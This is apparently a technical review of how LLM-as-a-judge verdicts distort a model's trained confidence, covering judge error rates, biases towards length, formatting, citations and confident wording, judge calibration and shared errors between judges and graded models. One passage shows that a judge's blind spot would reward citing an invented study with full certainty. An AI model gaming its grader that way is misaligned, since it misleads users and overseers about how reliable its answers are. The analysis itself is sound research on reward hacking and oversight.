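When answers have a 75% chance of being correct, the judge's errors cancel, because out of 100 such answers it wrongly rejects 7.5 and wrongly accepts 7.5 on average. The model is overconfident below that point and underconfident above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a judge with the same error rates to show the same pattern in a model's overall accuracy, which the judge overstates below 75% and understates above it. For other judges, the errors cancel at *a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*), where *a* is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and *b* is the share of correct answers it accepts. This point is high for a lenient judge, which accepts many wrong answers and rejects few correct ones, so the model is overconfident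 across almost the whole range of probabilities.

The learned confidence always stays between 30% and 90%. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, the system withholds an answer when the model's confidence is below a chosen threshold. If this judge had supplied the verdicts, a threshold of 25% would let through every answer, including those with no chance of being right, and a threshold of 95% would withhold every answer, including those certain to be right.

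A threshold of 50% fails too. An answer with an even chance of being correct gets a confidence of 60%, so the threshold should be 60%. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule, which in this notation is a threshold of (*a* + *b*)/2. Someone who keeps using 50% will trust answers whose true probability of being correct is between a third and a half, even though these are more likely wrong than right.

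The learned confidences still rank the answers correctly, however, as long as *b* is larger than *a*, because a higher true probability then always gives a higher learned confidence. Menon and colleagues also prove that, when error rates are constant, the AUROC calculated from the faulty labels is a linear function of the AUROC calculated from the truth. The same ordering of the answers is therefore best by both measures, and finding it doesn't require knowing the error rates.

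Model B in the table of ten answers shows both effects. If it learned perfectly from this judge, its calibrated confidences of 80% and 20% would become 78% and 42%. Its AUROC would stay at 0.80, but its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.12 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18. Over many answers like these, an AUROC calculated from the judge's verdicts would be about 0.69, lower only because of the errors in those verdicts.

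More verdicts from the same judge don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Hanada and Futami add that a majority vote among several annotators doesn't in general remove the distortion either. Someone who knew *a* and *b* could solve the formula for *m*, but this works only if the rates are constant.

### When the model can recognise the judge's weak points

Constant rates are a strong assumption. A judge may be more accurate on geography than on medicine, or more lenient towards confident prose. The formula still holds for each kind of answer that the model can recognise, but each kind has its own *a* and *b*. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) state this general version in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. When the rates vary, the model's confidence may no longer rank answers by how likely they are to be correct.

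A judge might accept any answer that cites a study, whether or not the study exists. For these answers *a* and *b* are both 1, so the learned confidence is 100% whatever the true probability. An answer that cites an invented study and has a 10% chance of being correct gets 100%, while an answer with no citation and a 95% chance of being correct gets 87% if the judge has the earlier rates for all other answers. The model also can't learn which of the answers that cite a study are better, because the judge accepts them all.

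The theorems of Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan do not cover the blind spot. They require the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates to add up to less than 1 for every answer, so that each verdict carries some information. In the blind spot the rates are 1 and 0, which add up to 1.

Much milder differences can also reverse the order. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of wrong answers and 95% of correct ones when the writing is fluent, and otherwise accepts 30% and 90%, as in the earlier example. The model then learns to give 74% confidence to a fluent answer with a 40% chance of being correct, and 72% to a clumsy answer with a 70% chance. The answer less likely to be correct ranks higher, even though the judge is better than chance on both kinds of answer.

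When the reward also trains the answers, a judge's blind spot also teaches the model to give worse answers. With the reward of Damani and colleagues, a model that accurately reports its chance of success earns the square of that chance on average. If a judge supplies the verdicts, this is the chance that the judge accepts the answer. The answer with the invented study then earns 1 and the sound answer earns 0.87², or about 0.76, so the best strategy is to cite an invented study and report complete certainty. This would not happen if the judge's error rates were constant, because the answer most likely to be accepted would also be the one most likely to be correct.

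Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove that a ranking can survive some variation in the error rates. In the judge's case, their conditions are roughly these:

- The error rates depend only on a quantity that puts the answers in the same order as their true probability of being correct.
- Both rates are highest for answers with about an even chance and fall towards either extreme.
- The false-rejection rate minus the false-acceptance rate never rises as the true probability rises.

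These conditions fit a person who labels handwritten digits and makes most mistakes on the ambiguous ones. In one experiment, the researchers flipped about 30% of the labels on handwritten 6s and 7s, concentrating the errors on hard cases. Two simple classifiers trained on those labels still classified 94% and 96% of clean test digits correctly. An AI judge that shares a popular misconception has the opposite pattern of errors. It wrongly accepts answers most often when they are almost certainly wrong, so the theorem gives no reassurance where it would be most useful.

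### What the theorems preserve

There is a well-known result that training can tolerate a lot of wrong labels, and it is true of accuracy. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, asked whether it is also true of the probabilities. They assume that the chance of a wrong label may vary from one input to the next, but doesn't depend on which label is the true one. With two classes, that chance must also stay below one half. For a judge, this means that an answer of a given kind has the same chance *w* of a wrong verdict whether it is correct or not. The formula becomes

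*w* + (1 − 2*w*)*m*,

which moves every probability towards 50% without moving it across. If *w* is 0.2, a true 95% becomes 77% and a true 5% becomes 23%.

Olmin and Lindsten study a flexible model that minimises a strictly proper loss, meaning a penalty whose expected value is lowest only when the model reports the true probability. They prove that, given unlimited data with such errors, the model still picks the same class as one trained on clean labels, so its accuracy is unharmed. However, its probabilities are less certain on average, and it is not calibrated with respect to the true labels. In a small demonstration, they trained a neural network to separate two classes of points arranged in circles. With 20% of the training labels flipped, its accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 99.2% when trained on clean labels, but its predictions were clearly more uncertain.

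For a trained confidence, the two classes are "correct" and "wrong", so the guarantee covers only whether an answer's confidence is above or below 50%. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones violates the assumption, which is why the 50% line moved in the earlier example.

Even under this assumption, the model can rank answers in the wrong order. If the judge errs 40% of the time on one kind of answer and 5% on another, the model learns 58% confidence for an answer of the first kind that is 90% likely to be correct, and 68% for an answer of the second kind that is 70% likely to be correct. Both stay above 50%, but the answer less likely to be correct ranks higher. Thresholds other than 50% also shift, as Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan show. A user who wants answers that are at least 90% likely to be correct would need a cut-off of 74% where the judge errs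 20% of the time and 86% where it errs 5%.

| Judge's error rates | Side of 50% | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every answer, correct or wrong | kept | kept |
| Constant, but different for correct and wrong answers | can change | kept |
| Vary between kinds of answer, but are the same for correct and wrong answers of each kind | kept | can change |
| Blind spot that accepts everything | can change | can change |

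The first three rows assume that the judge is better than chance on every kind of answer. Calibration generally fails in all four.

Researchers have designed "robust" penalties, or losses, whose best report stays the same when some labels are wrong. Under suitable conditions on the errors, one of these is the absolute difference between report and outcome, but it pushes a model towards certainty even with perfect labels. Olmin and Lindsten prove that no robust loss is strictly proper. A strictly proper loss has a single best report, which is the true probability when labels are clean and the probability that the judge accepts when they are noisy. Because these probabilities differ, the best report changes and the loss isn't robust. A developer who doesn't know the judge's error rates therefore can't expect to recover the true probabilities just by choosing another penalty of this kind.

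### The judge's mistakes and the judge's doubts

A judge that gives probabilities can also be overconfident or underconfident. Suppose it gives 95% to every answer in some recognisable group, but only 80% of those answers are correct. A model trained on the judge's probabilities learns to be 95% confident in those answers. If every probability above one half counts as a yes, a model trained on the judge's verdicts learns to be 100% confident, which is 20 points too high. The judge's miscalibration accounts for 15 of those points, and converting its probabilities to verdicts adds the other 5.

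Training on a judge's probabilities, which preserve its doubt, isn't always better than training on its verdicts. In the earlier example, a model learned 60% confidence from the probabilities and 100% from the verdicts. If 95% of the answers were correct, 100% would be much closer to the truth, but only by luck, since the model would also learn 100% from the verdicts if only 55% were correct.

A model trained on the judge's verdicts learns 100% confidence only if the judge always gives its likelier answer. Language models often choose their words at random instead, in proportion to the probabilities they have calculated. A judge working this way would say yes to 95% of the answers in the group and no to the rest, so a model trained on its verdicts would learn 95%, as it would from the probabilities. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves the general point that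 labels drawn at random from a distribution give the same expected penalty as the distribution itself.

One experiment used 10,000 small photographs that many people had labelled, sometimes differently. Image classifiers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.019 whether they were trained on the full spread of human labels or on one label per picture, drawn at random again on every pass through the data. Training on the majority label gave an ECE of 0.070. Keeping each drawn label for 50 passes raised the logarithmic penalty, measured against the human labels, from 0.50 to 0.67. A developer who collects one verdict per answer and trains on it repeatedly is in a similar position, and the model may start to memorise which way each verdict happened to go.

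Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, made a similar comparison with language models. They trained small "student" models, with 198 million parameters, on a "teacher" model's next-word predictions. Students that learned from all the teacher's probabilities were well calibrated on real text. Students that learned only from the teacher's top choice were overconfident on real text but well calibrated at predicting that choice.

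Longer training widened this split. Students trained on the teacher's top choice became better calibrated against that choice and worse calibrated against real text. The theory predicts this, because a model that learns its labels better gets closer to the process that produced them. If that process differs from the truth, better learning can make the model's confidence less accurate.

The experiment was about predicting the next word, not whether an answer is correct. Its teachers were well calibrated, so the students had good probabilities to copy. If a judge gives 95% to answers that are correct 80% of the time, a student trained on it would learn to give them 95% too.

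### How real models depart from the ideal

No real model has unlimited data or perfect flexibility, so the most important question is whether a real model's confidence still follows the judge's acceptance rate.

Minimizing a logarithmic penalty can leave a model badly calibrated if the model isn't flexible enough. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give an example in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. Half the data are negative examples spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half are positive examples spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. A smooth curve can't follow these steps, and the curve with the lowest penalty is badly calibrated. Logistic regression could also produce a flat line at 50%, which would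 be perfectly calibrated but have a higher penalty.

The same paper shows that a model can be far from ideal and still be calibrated. A model is close to calibrated if no simple adjustment to its finished numbers, such as turning every 90% into 80%, would noticeably lower its penalty, and miscalibrated otherwise. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the result to predictions with more than two outcomes. Błasiok and colleagues argue that large networks trained on plenty of data plausibly meet this condition, because training would already have made such an easy adjustment.

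In both papers, calibration means agreement with the labels in the penalty, which are verdicts when a judge supplies them. A model that can't separate easy questions from hard ones can therefore still be calibrated to the judge, and its confidence will be distorted too, because the formula is linear and so also holds for averages. If the judge's error rates are constant, a group of answers that all get the same confidence will have an acceptance rate of *a* + (*b* − *a*) × the group's true accuracy.

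Limited data adds random error. Suppose the judge accepts 42% of answers of some kind, but only 20% are correct. The acceptance rate in a sample of 100 will typically differ from 42% by about 5 points, and in a sample of 10,000 by about half a point. A larger sample doesn't reduce the 22-point gap between the judge's underlying acceptance rate and the share of answers that are correct.

A model that trains too long on a small set may also memorise individual verdicts. In Olmin and Lindsten's experiment with handwritten digits, the network eventually matched nearly all of its training labels, including the wrong ones, while its accuracy on clean test digits fell. They describe the network as first approaching the best available probabilities, then drifting away as it overfits. Stopping early can avoid this drift, but under a strictly proper loss, the probabilities the network first approaches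 already reflect the noise in the labels.

#### Can a model do better than its judge?

Some research suggests that a strong student model trained on the imperfect labels of a weaker teacher model can become more accurate than its teacher, an effect called "weak-to-strong generalization". *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses simple mathematical models and finds several ways this can happen. Limiting how closely the student fits its labels can stop it from copying the teacher's errors. The student can also combine easy features learned from the teacher with harder ones from its own, broader pre-training.

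When training stops can also matter. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting with plentiful data, the student fits every correctly labelled example at some point in training. It also cites earlier experiments on reward modelling and language tasks in which stopping early avoided the harm done by longer training.

A confidence trained on verdicts might benefit in the same way if the judge's errors are scattered, since scattered errors are harder to learn than a general rule about which answers are right. A blind spot, however, is itself a general rule. "Answers that cite a study pass" may be easier to learn than the facts that decide whether the answers are true, in which case a model stopped early would have learned the rule but not the facts. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) finds a related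 limit. Its student can suppress the random part of the teacher's error but can't recover anything the teacher couldn't represent.

That student has no other source of knowledge, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text before any judge grades it, so the more hopeful analysis by Moniri and Hassani may fit language models better. But all three papers are about the student's accuracy or overall error, and a student can be more accurate than its teacher and still be badly calibrated.

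#### A wrong target can still be an improvement

The change in ECE also depends on the model's starting confidence, as it did with CONQORD. Suppose that before this training, a model gives 95% confidence to answers that are correct 20% of the time. Training on verdicts from the judge in the first example would pull that confidence towards 42%. If training stopped halfway, the model would report about 68%, which is still much too high but much better than 95%. A drop in ECE after training is therefore not evidence that the judge was accurate.

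*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports a case in which corrupting some of the training labels pushed classifiers' confidence past the right level. Without added errors, average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above accuracy.

| Labels corrupted | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| none | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10%, at random | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
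| 20%, at random | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40%, at random | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20%, between easily confused options | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

Random errors lower confidence, as the formula predicts when every answer is equally likely to be misjudged. At a 10% error rate, the ECE is slightly better than with no errors, although the classifier goes from overconfident to underconfident. The study ran each noisy condition only once, so small differences between the rows mean little.

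This experiment used the wrong labels twice, as training targets and in the held-back examples used to fit the temperature at the end. No run separated the two effects. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a thesis largely about medical images, found that calibration methods are more sensitive to wrong labels than network training is. A model trained by the procedure of Kapoor and colleagues could therefore avoid learning the grader's errors during training and still be affected by them when the temperature is fitted.

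## How often are judges wrong, and do they know when they are?

How much a judge distorts a model's confidence depends on the judge's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates. Most studies instead report the percentage of verdicts on which the judge and a person agree. On easy material the choice of measure hardly matters, because both error rates are close to zero.

### With a reference answer

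Answers to short factual questions are easy to judge. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge given the correct answer agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of questions with one right answer and 99.3% of questions with several.

Judges also do much better than word matching. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) collected answers from 36 models on 15 tasks. For questions about a given passage, its automatic baseline was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. On CoQA, one such set, ROUGE-L gave the right verdict on 67% of answers, Qwen-3 14B on 81% and Gemma-3 12B on 90%. These two judges beat the automatic methods on all 15 tasks. Another language model supplied the "right" verdicts, but people who checked a sample, making 3,212 annotations, agreed with it 97.5% of the time. That agreement is high enough to establish gaps of 14 or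 23 points, but not gaps of one or two.

A Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters did worse than the automatic methods on 14 of the 15 tasks, and so did JudgeLM-33B, a far larger model built specifically for judging.

Longer answers are harder to grade. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and agreed on 88% of them. The judge accepted 3% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the correct ones, sometimes for being accurate but not specific enough. Other judges err in the opposite direction. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had several judges grade GPT-4's answers to 1,000 trivia and search questions that people had already labelled. The judges are old, but the study gives both error rates. The last two columns below apply the formula for an ideal learner to answers with a 20% and a 90% chance of being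 correct, assuming constant error rates.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Learned confidence, truth 20% | Learned confidence, truth 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Case Law* judge | 88% | 3% | 15% | 20% | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 87% | 8% | 14% | 24% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | 7% | 33% | 85% |
| Llama-3-70B | 91% | 32% | 5% | 45% | 89% |
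| Llama-3-8B | 87% | 53% | 5% | 62% | 91% |

The first and last judges agree with people almost equally often, but a model trained on one would learn to give an answer 20% confidence, and a model trained on the other 62%. Agreement rates don't show this difference because most of the answers were correct. Only 156 of the 1,000 trivia answers were wrong, so Llama-3-8B could accept half of the wrong ones with little loss of agreement. A developer who knows only that a judge is "88% accurate" can't tell whether it will make a model overconfident or underconfident.

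A judge may also ignore the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced reference answers with different ones and wrote candidate answers to match either the old reference or the new. A judge that follows its instructions accepts any answer that matches the reference it is given. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.5% with the original references and 49.8% with random replacements, about what it would get by rejecting every answer. It usually erred by rejecting an answer that matched the new reference.

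Some of those replacements were absurd, such as naming a man who never played football as the best goalkeeper, but GPT-4o still fell to 77.1% with plausible ones. Lee and colleagues' figures suggest that the problem is shrinking, although they call it a fundamental limitation. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of four question sets, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 14 points on SciQ, compared with 49 for the ordinary version. Where the problem remains, it would lower the confidence target when the answering model has better information than the judge and gives a correct answer that contradicts what the judge learned in training, such as the name of a recently elected official.

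### Without a reference answer

Judges agree much less with the truth when they have no reference answer, as Chandak and colleagues found for mathematics problems. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs of responses to problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One response in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong, and the judge has to pick the better one. The best judge, Qwen3-235B, was right 77% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for GPT-4.1.

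Six of the 14 judges scored below the 50% that guessing would give, and Mistral-Nemo scored 20%. Tian and colleagues don't explain how a judge could do so much worse than guessing, so I would put little weight on the lowest figures. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably more accurate on such pairs.

Even a recent judge can be lenient. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. Human raters and a GPT-5.4 judge, which saw the passages the chatbot had retrieved, scored its answers from 0 to 2. The average scores for whether the answers followed those passages were close, 1.67 from the judge and 1.63 from people. For correctness, the judge averaged 1.44 and people 1.24, and their agreement on individual answers was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.14, where 1 is perfect). One possible reason is that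 an answer can follow a passage and still be wrong because the passage doesn't settle the question. If a developer halved the correctness scores and used them as confidence targets, the average target would be 72% with the judge's scores and 62% with the human ones.

### What sways a verdict besides the truth

Systematic errors are the most damaging because they can reverse the ranking of answers. Judges favour answers by similar models, and an answer's length, layout, position, citations and tone also affect their verdicts.

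*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured these reactions in 11 LLM judges and 7 reward models. The researchers took pairs of responses for which people had recorded a preference. For most features, such as extra length, a language model rewrote each pair to add the feature to the worse response and remove it from the better one. For position, they moved the worse response from second place to first. The table gives the percentage of a judge's originally correct choices that became wrong.

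| Judge | Length | Formatting | Citations | Assertive wording | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 7.9 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 17.7 | 45.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 28.2 | 35.3 | 52.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 3.6 | 6.3 | – |

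These percentages overstate the bias of the better judges, because a judge sometimes switches its choice for no reason. Over all twelve features in the study, the changes turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct choices into wrong ones and 291 of its wrong choices into correct ones. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the numbers were 1,087 and 118, so its bias is clear.

Accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor predictor of this weakness. The Skywork reward model in the table and another one built on Llama 3.1 8B each chose correctly on 83% of the original pairs. The changes overturned 11% of the first model's correct choices and 23% of the second's.

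#### Length and formatting

In paired comparisons, length and neat formatting both help the worse response, so they would raise the confidence target for long or neatly formatted answers whether or not they are correct. For some good judges, the effect of formatting persists more than that of length. Formatting overturned about a fifth of the correct choices of both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Skywork reward model.

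Length influences judges less when the answers clearly differ in quality. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) lengthened responses to mathematics and science questions without adding content. Six judges kept their original choice in 88% to 98% of the 500 pairs.

The preference for long answers can even reverse when a judge scores one answer at a time. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, asked judges to score answers from 1 to 10 under a detailed rubric. Padding lowered GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 8.78. Confidence training often uses verdicts on single answers, whereas reward models learn from comparisons, so the familiar warning that judges prefer long answers applies more safely to reward-model scores than to yes/no verdicts.

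#### Position

To measure the effect of position, Ye and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses in 439 pairs. GPT-4o chose the same response in 78% of them. When they repeated the question unchanged, it chose the same response in 93%, so the order accounts for roughly 15 percentage points.

A judge that sees only one answer can't have position bias, though it can still be sensitive to option order, which Agnihotri and Kapoor corrected for. When the judge compares answers, the effect on the target depends on how the developer orders each pair. If the order is random, position bias adds errors in both directions and pulls the target towards 50%. If the model's own answer always comes first and the judge favours the first position, the target is too high for every answer.

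#### Cited authority

Ye and colleagues tested a milder version of the earlier example of a judge that accepts any answer with a citation. They added invented citations to the weaker response in 150 pairs. GPT-4o kept its choice in 79% of pairs, compared with 93% when the comparison was repeated unchanged. Claude 3.5 kept its choice in 87%, compared with 92%. Invented books and quotations had more influence than invented web addresses. In the newer test by Zhou and colleagues, citations overturned only 3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct choices.

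Gao and colleagues found the reverse with single answers. Wrong or irrelevant citations cut the average score GPT-4o gave from 9.12 to 3.94. The size of this drop is puzzling, because the researchers had kept an altered answer only if a GPT-4o judge gave it at least 9. The test also covered just 50 questions. Still, a judge that marks an answer down for a bad citation would lower the confidence target, while one that gives the answer a higher score because of the citation would raise it. A developer has to test the particular judge to find out which will happen.

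#### Hedged and confident wording

Tone deserves more attention than the other features because a model that is learning to express doubt is likely to change its tone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested whether tone affects judges' verdicts. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, once with hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" and once with confident phrases such as "I am confident that", and human annotators checked the rewrites. The judges had the reference answer and only had to decide whether each answer was correct.

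When GPT-4o judged GPT-4's answers, it accepted 92.7% of the correct ones in neutral wording, 91.2% in confident wording and 73.7% in hedged wording. It accepted 17.9% of the wrong ones in neutral wording and 11.4% in hedged wording. If each answer in a group had an 80% chance of being correct, a model that learned this judge's acceptance rates exactly would give the answers 78% confidence in neutral wording and 61% in hedged wording, although the facts in them are the same.

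The penalty for hedging varied a lot between judges. Llama-3-8B's acceptance of correct answers fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. The penalty also varied with the system that wrote the answers. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct answers fell by only 6.6 points when they came from another system, New Bing. Hedging barely affected human graders, whose accuracy was 87.3% on neutral answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

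Newer judges still penalise hedging, at least when they rate quality. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in a more and a less confident style. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed them. The confident versions did better, and the effect was strong and consistent across models. The two versions differed mainly in hedging, with 0.8 hedges per thousand words in the confident papers and 13.6 in the hedged ones. The hedged versions scored lower on an automatic check of factual consistency (0.895 compared with 0.965), so some may have made slightly weaker claims, which would justify part of the difference in reviews.

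This bias could reinforce itself in confidence training. If a model writes "I'm not sure" before a correct answer and the judge rejects the answer because of that phrase, training on the verdict reinforces the model's doubt. If the reward also trains the answers, the model has an incentive to stop hedging altogether. Developers can avoid much of this by removing expressions of doubt before the judge sees the answer. Judge prompts like the one in *OpenResearcher* leave the stated confidence in, because the judge also has to extract it. The 2024 experiment used phrases rather than percentages, so it doesn't establish that a stated "60%" has the same effect.

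### How confident judges are in their verdicts

Researchers can measure a judge's confidence by asking it for a number, reading the token probability of its verdict word, or asking the same question several times and counting how often the majority verdict comes up.

Tian and colleagues tested all three methods on JudgeBench, with ten repetitions for the last. The table shows five of their judges. The fourth column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, for a reason explained below.

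| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated number | Accuracy plus ECE | ECE, repeated samples | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.121 | 88.9% | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 89.5% | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.7% | 0.327 | 88.4% | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 89.0% | 0.471 | 0.451 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 0.570 | 83.9% | 0.674 | 0.661 |

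If a judge is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding its ECE and accuracy gives its average confidence. For other judges, the sum is an upper limit on average confidence. In the table, accuracy ranges from 27% to 77%, but the sum stays between 84% and 90%. The judges evidently state a confidence of nearly 90% on average, however often they are right. The more accurate judges have a lower ECE mainly because their accuracy is closer to their average confidence, which varies little between judges.

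Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, studied the effect of size more systematically. Seven open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters decided whether students' science answers met particular rubric items. From the small models to the large ones, average accuracy rose from 72.4% to 75.3%, and the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.197 to 0.142. By the same reasoning, the rise in accuracy alone would explain about half of that fall. The ECE of token probabilities got slightly worse, rising from 0.226 to 0.242. The abstract calls the larger models' calibration substantially better, but the results section calls the gains mixed, which fits the numbers better.

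More reasoning didn't reliably improve calibration either. The reasoning version of Qwen3-80B was better calibrated than the ordinary version on long chemistry answers but worse on two sets of short answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the best calibrated of the seven, changing the amount of reasoning changed ECE by less than 0.01 on each set.

Asking judges to state their confidence as a number worked best overall in this study, with an average ECE of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for five repeated samples and 0.235 for token probabilities. Repeated sampling did worse because all five verdicts agreed in 89.5% of cases, which gives a confidence of 100%. A judge with a firm misconception will give the same wrong verdict every time, so agreement doesn't show that the verdict is right. On JudgeBench, repeated sampling gave a higher ECE than the stated number for nine of the 14 judges, but not for DeepSeek-R1.

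*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the earlier evidence on stated numbers as mixed, since they can be useful for question answering but are often too high or stuck on round numbers. Token probabilities can also become useless when the judge has to write its verdict in a structured format. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that they exceed 0.999 in that case, so a confidence target taken from them is practically a yes/no verdict.

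An overconfident judge makes targets too extreme in both directions. If it assigns a 95% probability to an answer being wrong, the target is 5%, when perhaps it should be 30%. Targets are too high on average only if the judge also accepts too many answers.

A judge's confidence could still be useful if it were lower on wrong verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B's confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones only modestly better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Qi and colleagues found that three Qwen3.5 judges tended to give higher token probabilities to their wrong verdicts than to their right ones, with AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.49. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues also calculated that, in the best case, a school could automatically accept 19.5% of gradings if at most 5% of the accepted ones were allowed to be wrong.

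## Do judges and the models they grade make the same mistakes?

A judge with a low overall false-acceptance rate can still accept many wrong answers of one kind, and this is likely when the judge and the answering model have learned the same falsehood.

Suppose 30 of a model's 100 answers are wrong. Ten of these repeat a misconception that the judge accepts half the time. The other 20 are slips, such as a miscopied date, which the judge accepts 5% of the time. On average, the judge accepts five of the ten and one of the 20, so its false-acceptance rate is 6 out of 30, or 20%.

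Suppose also that the judge accepts all 70 correct answers. The model can recognise the ten answers about the misconception as a group, but it can't tell its slips from its correct answers. The table shows what an ideal learner would learn from this judge, and from another judge that accepts 20% of each kind of wrong answer.

| Answers | Share correct | Learned confidence, judge shares the misconception | Learned confidence, judge's errors spread evenly |
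|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 misconceptions | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| The other 90 | 78% | 79% | 82% |
| All 100, on average | 70% | 76% | 76% |

Both judges pass 76 answers and have the same error rates, so a developer can't tell from those figures which one is safer. The judge that shares the misconception gives almost perfect targets for 90 answers, but a target of 50% for ten that are certainly wrong. Solving the earlier formula with a constant false-acceptance rate of 20% would only lower that 50% to 38%. The model also had most to learn about these ten answers, because it doesn't know that it is mistaken and could only have found out from the labels.

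### Measuring shared mistakes

Two models' errors are correlated when the models make the same mistakes more often than their separate error rates would produce by chance. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this because accurate models agree mostly when both are right. For example, two models that are each 95% accurate, with unrelated errors, give the same answer to about 90% of questions.

Now suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. They are both right on 72 questions and both wrong on 12, and on 9 of those 12 they choose the same wrong option, so they agree on 81 questions. They agree less often than the 95% accurate models, but their mistakes overlap heavily.

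In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measure how often two models give the same wrong answer on the questions they both get wrong. In the example, this is 9 out of 12, or 75%. If each model chose at random among the three wrong options, it would be 33%.

This measure leaves out how often the models fail together. With unrelated errors, both would be wrong on only about 4 of the 100 questions, not 12. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, include that overlap in a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

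CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would agree. Here it is 0.8 × 0.8 (both are right) plus 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ (both choose the same wrong option), or 0.653. CAPA is therefore (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), about 0.45. The two 95% accurate models score 0, and the maximum is 1. The full version uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options, so two models that are nearly split between the same two options don't count as completely disagreeing when they pick different ones.

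Neither measure shows why two models make the same mistake. A tempting wrong option in a question can mislead even unrelated models. The cause hardly matters for confidence training, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer correct.

### How much models have in common

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Hugging Face's leaderboard (349 models, 12,032 questions), this happened 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices. On Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions), the figures were 60% and 33%. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

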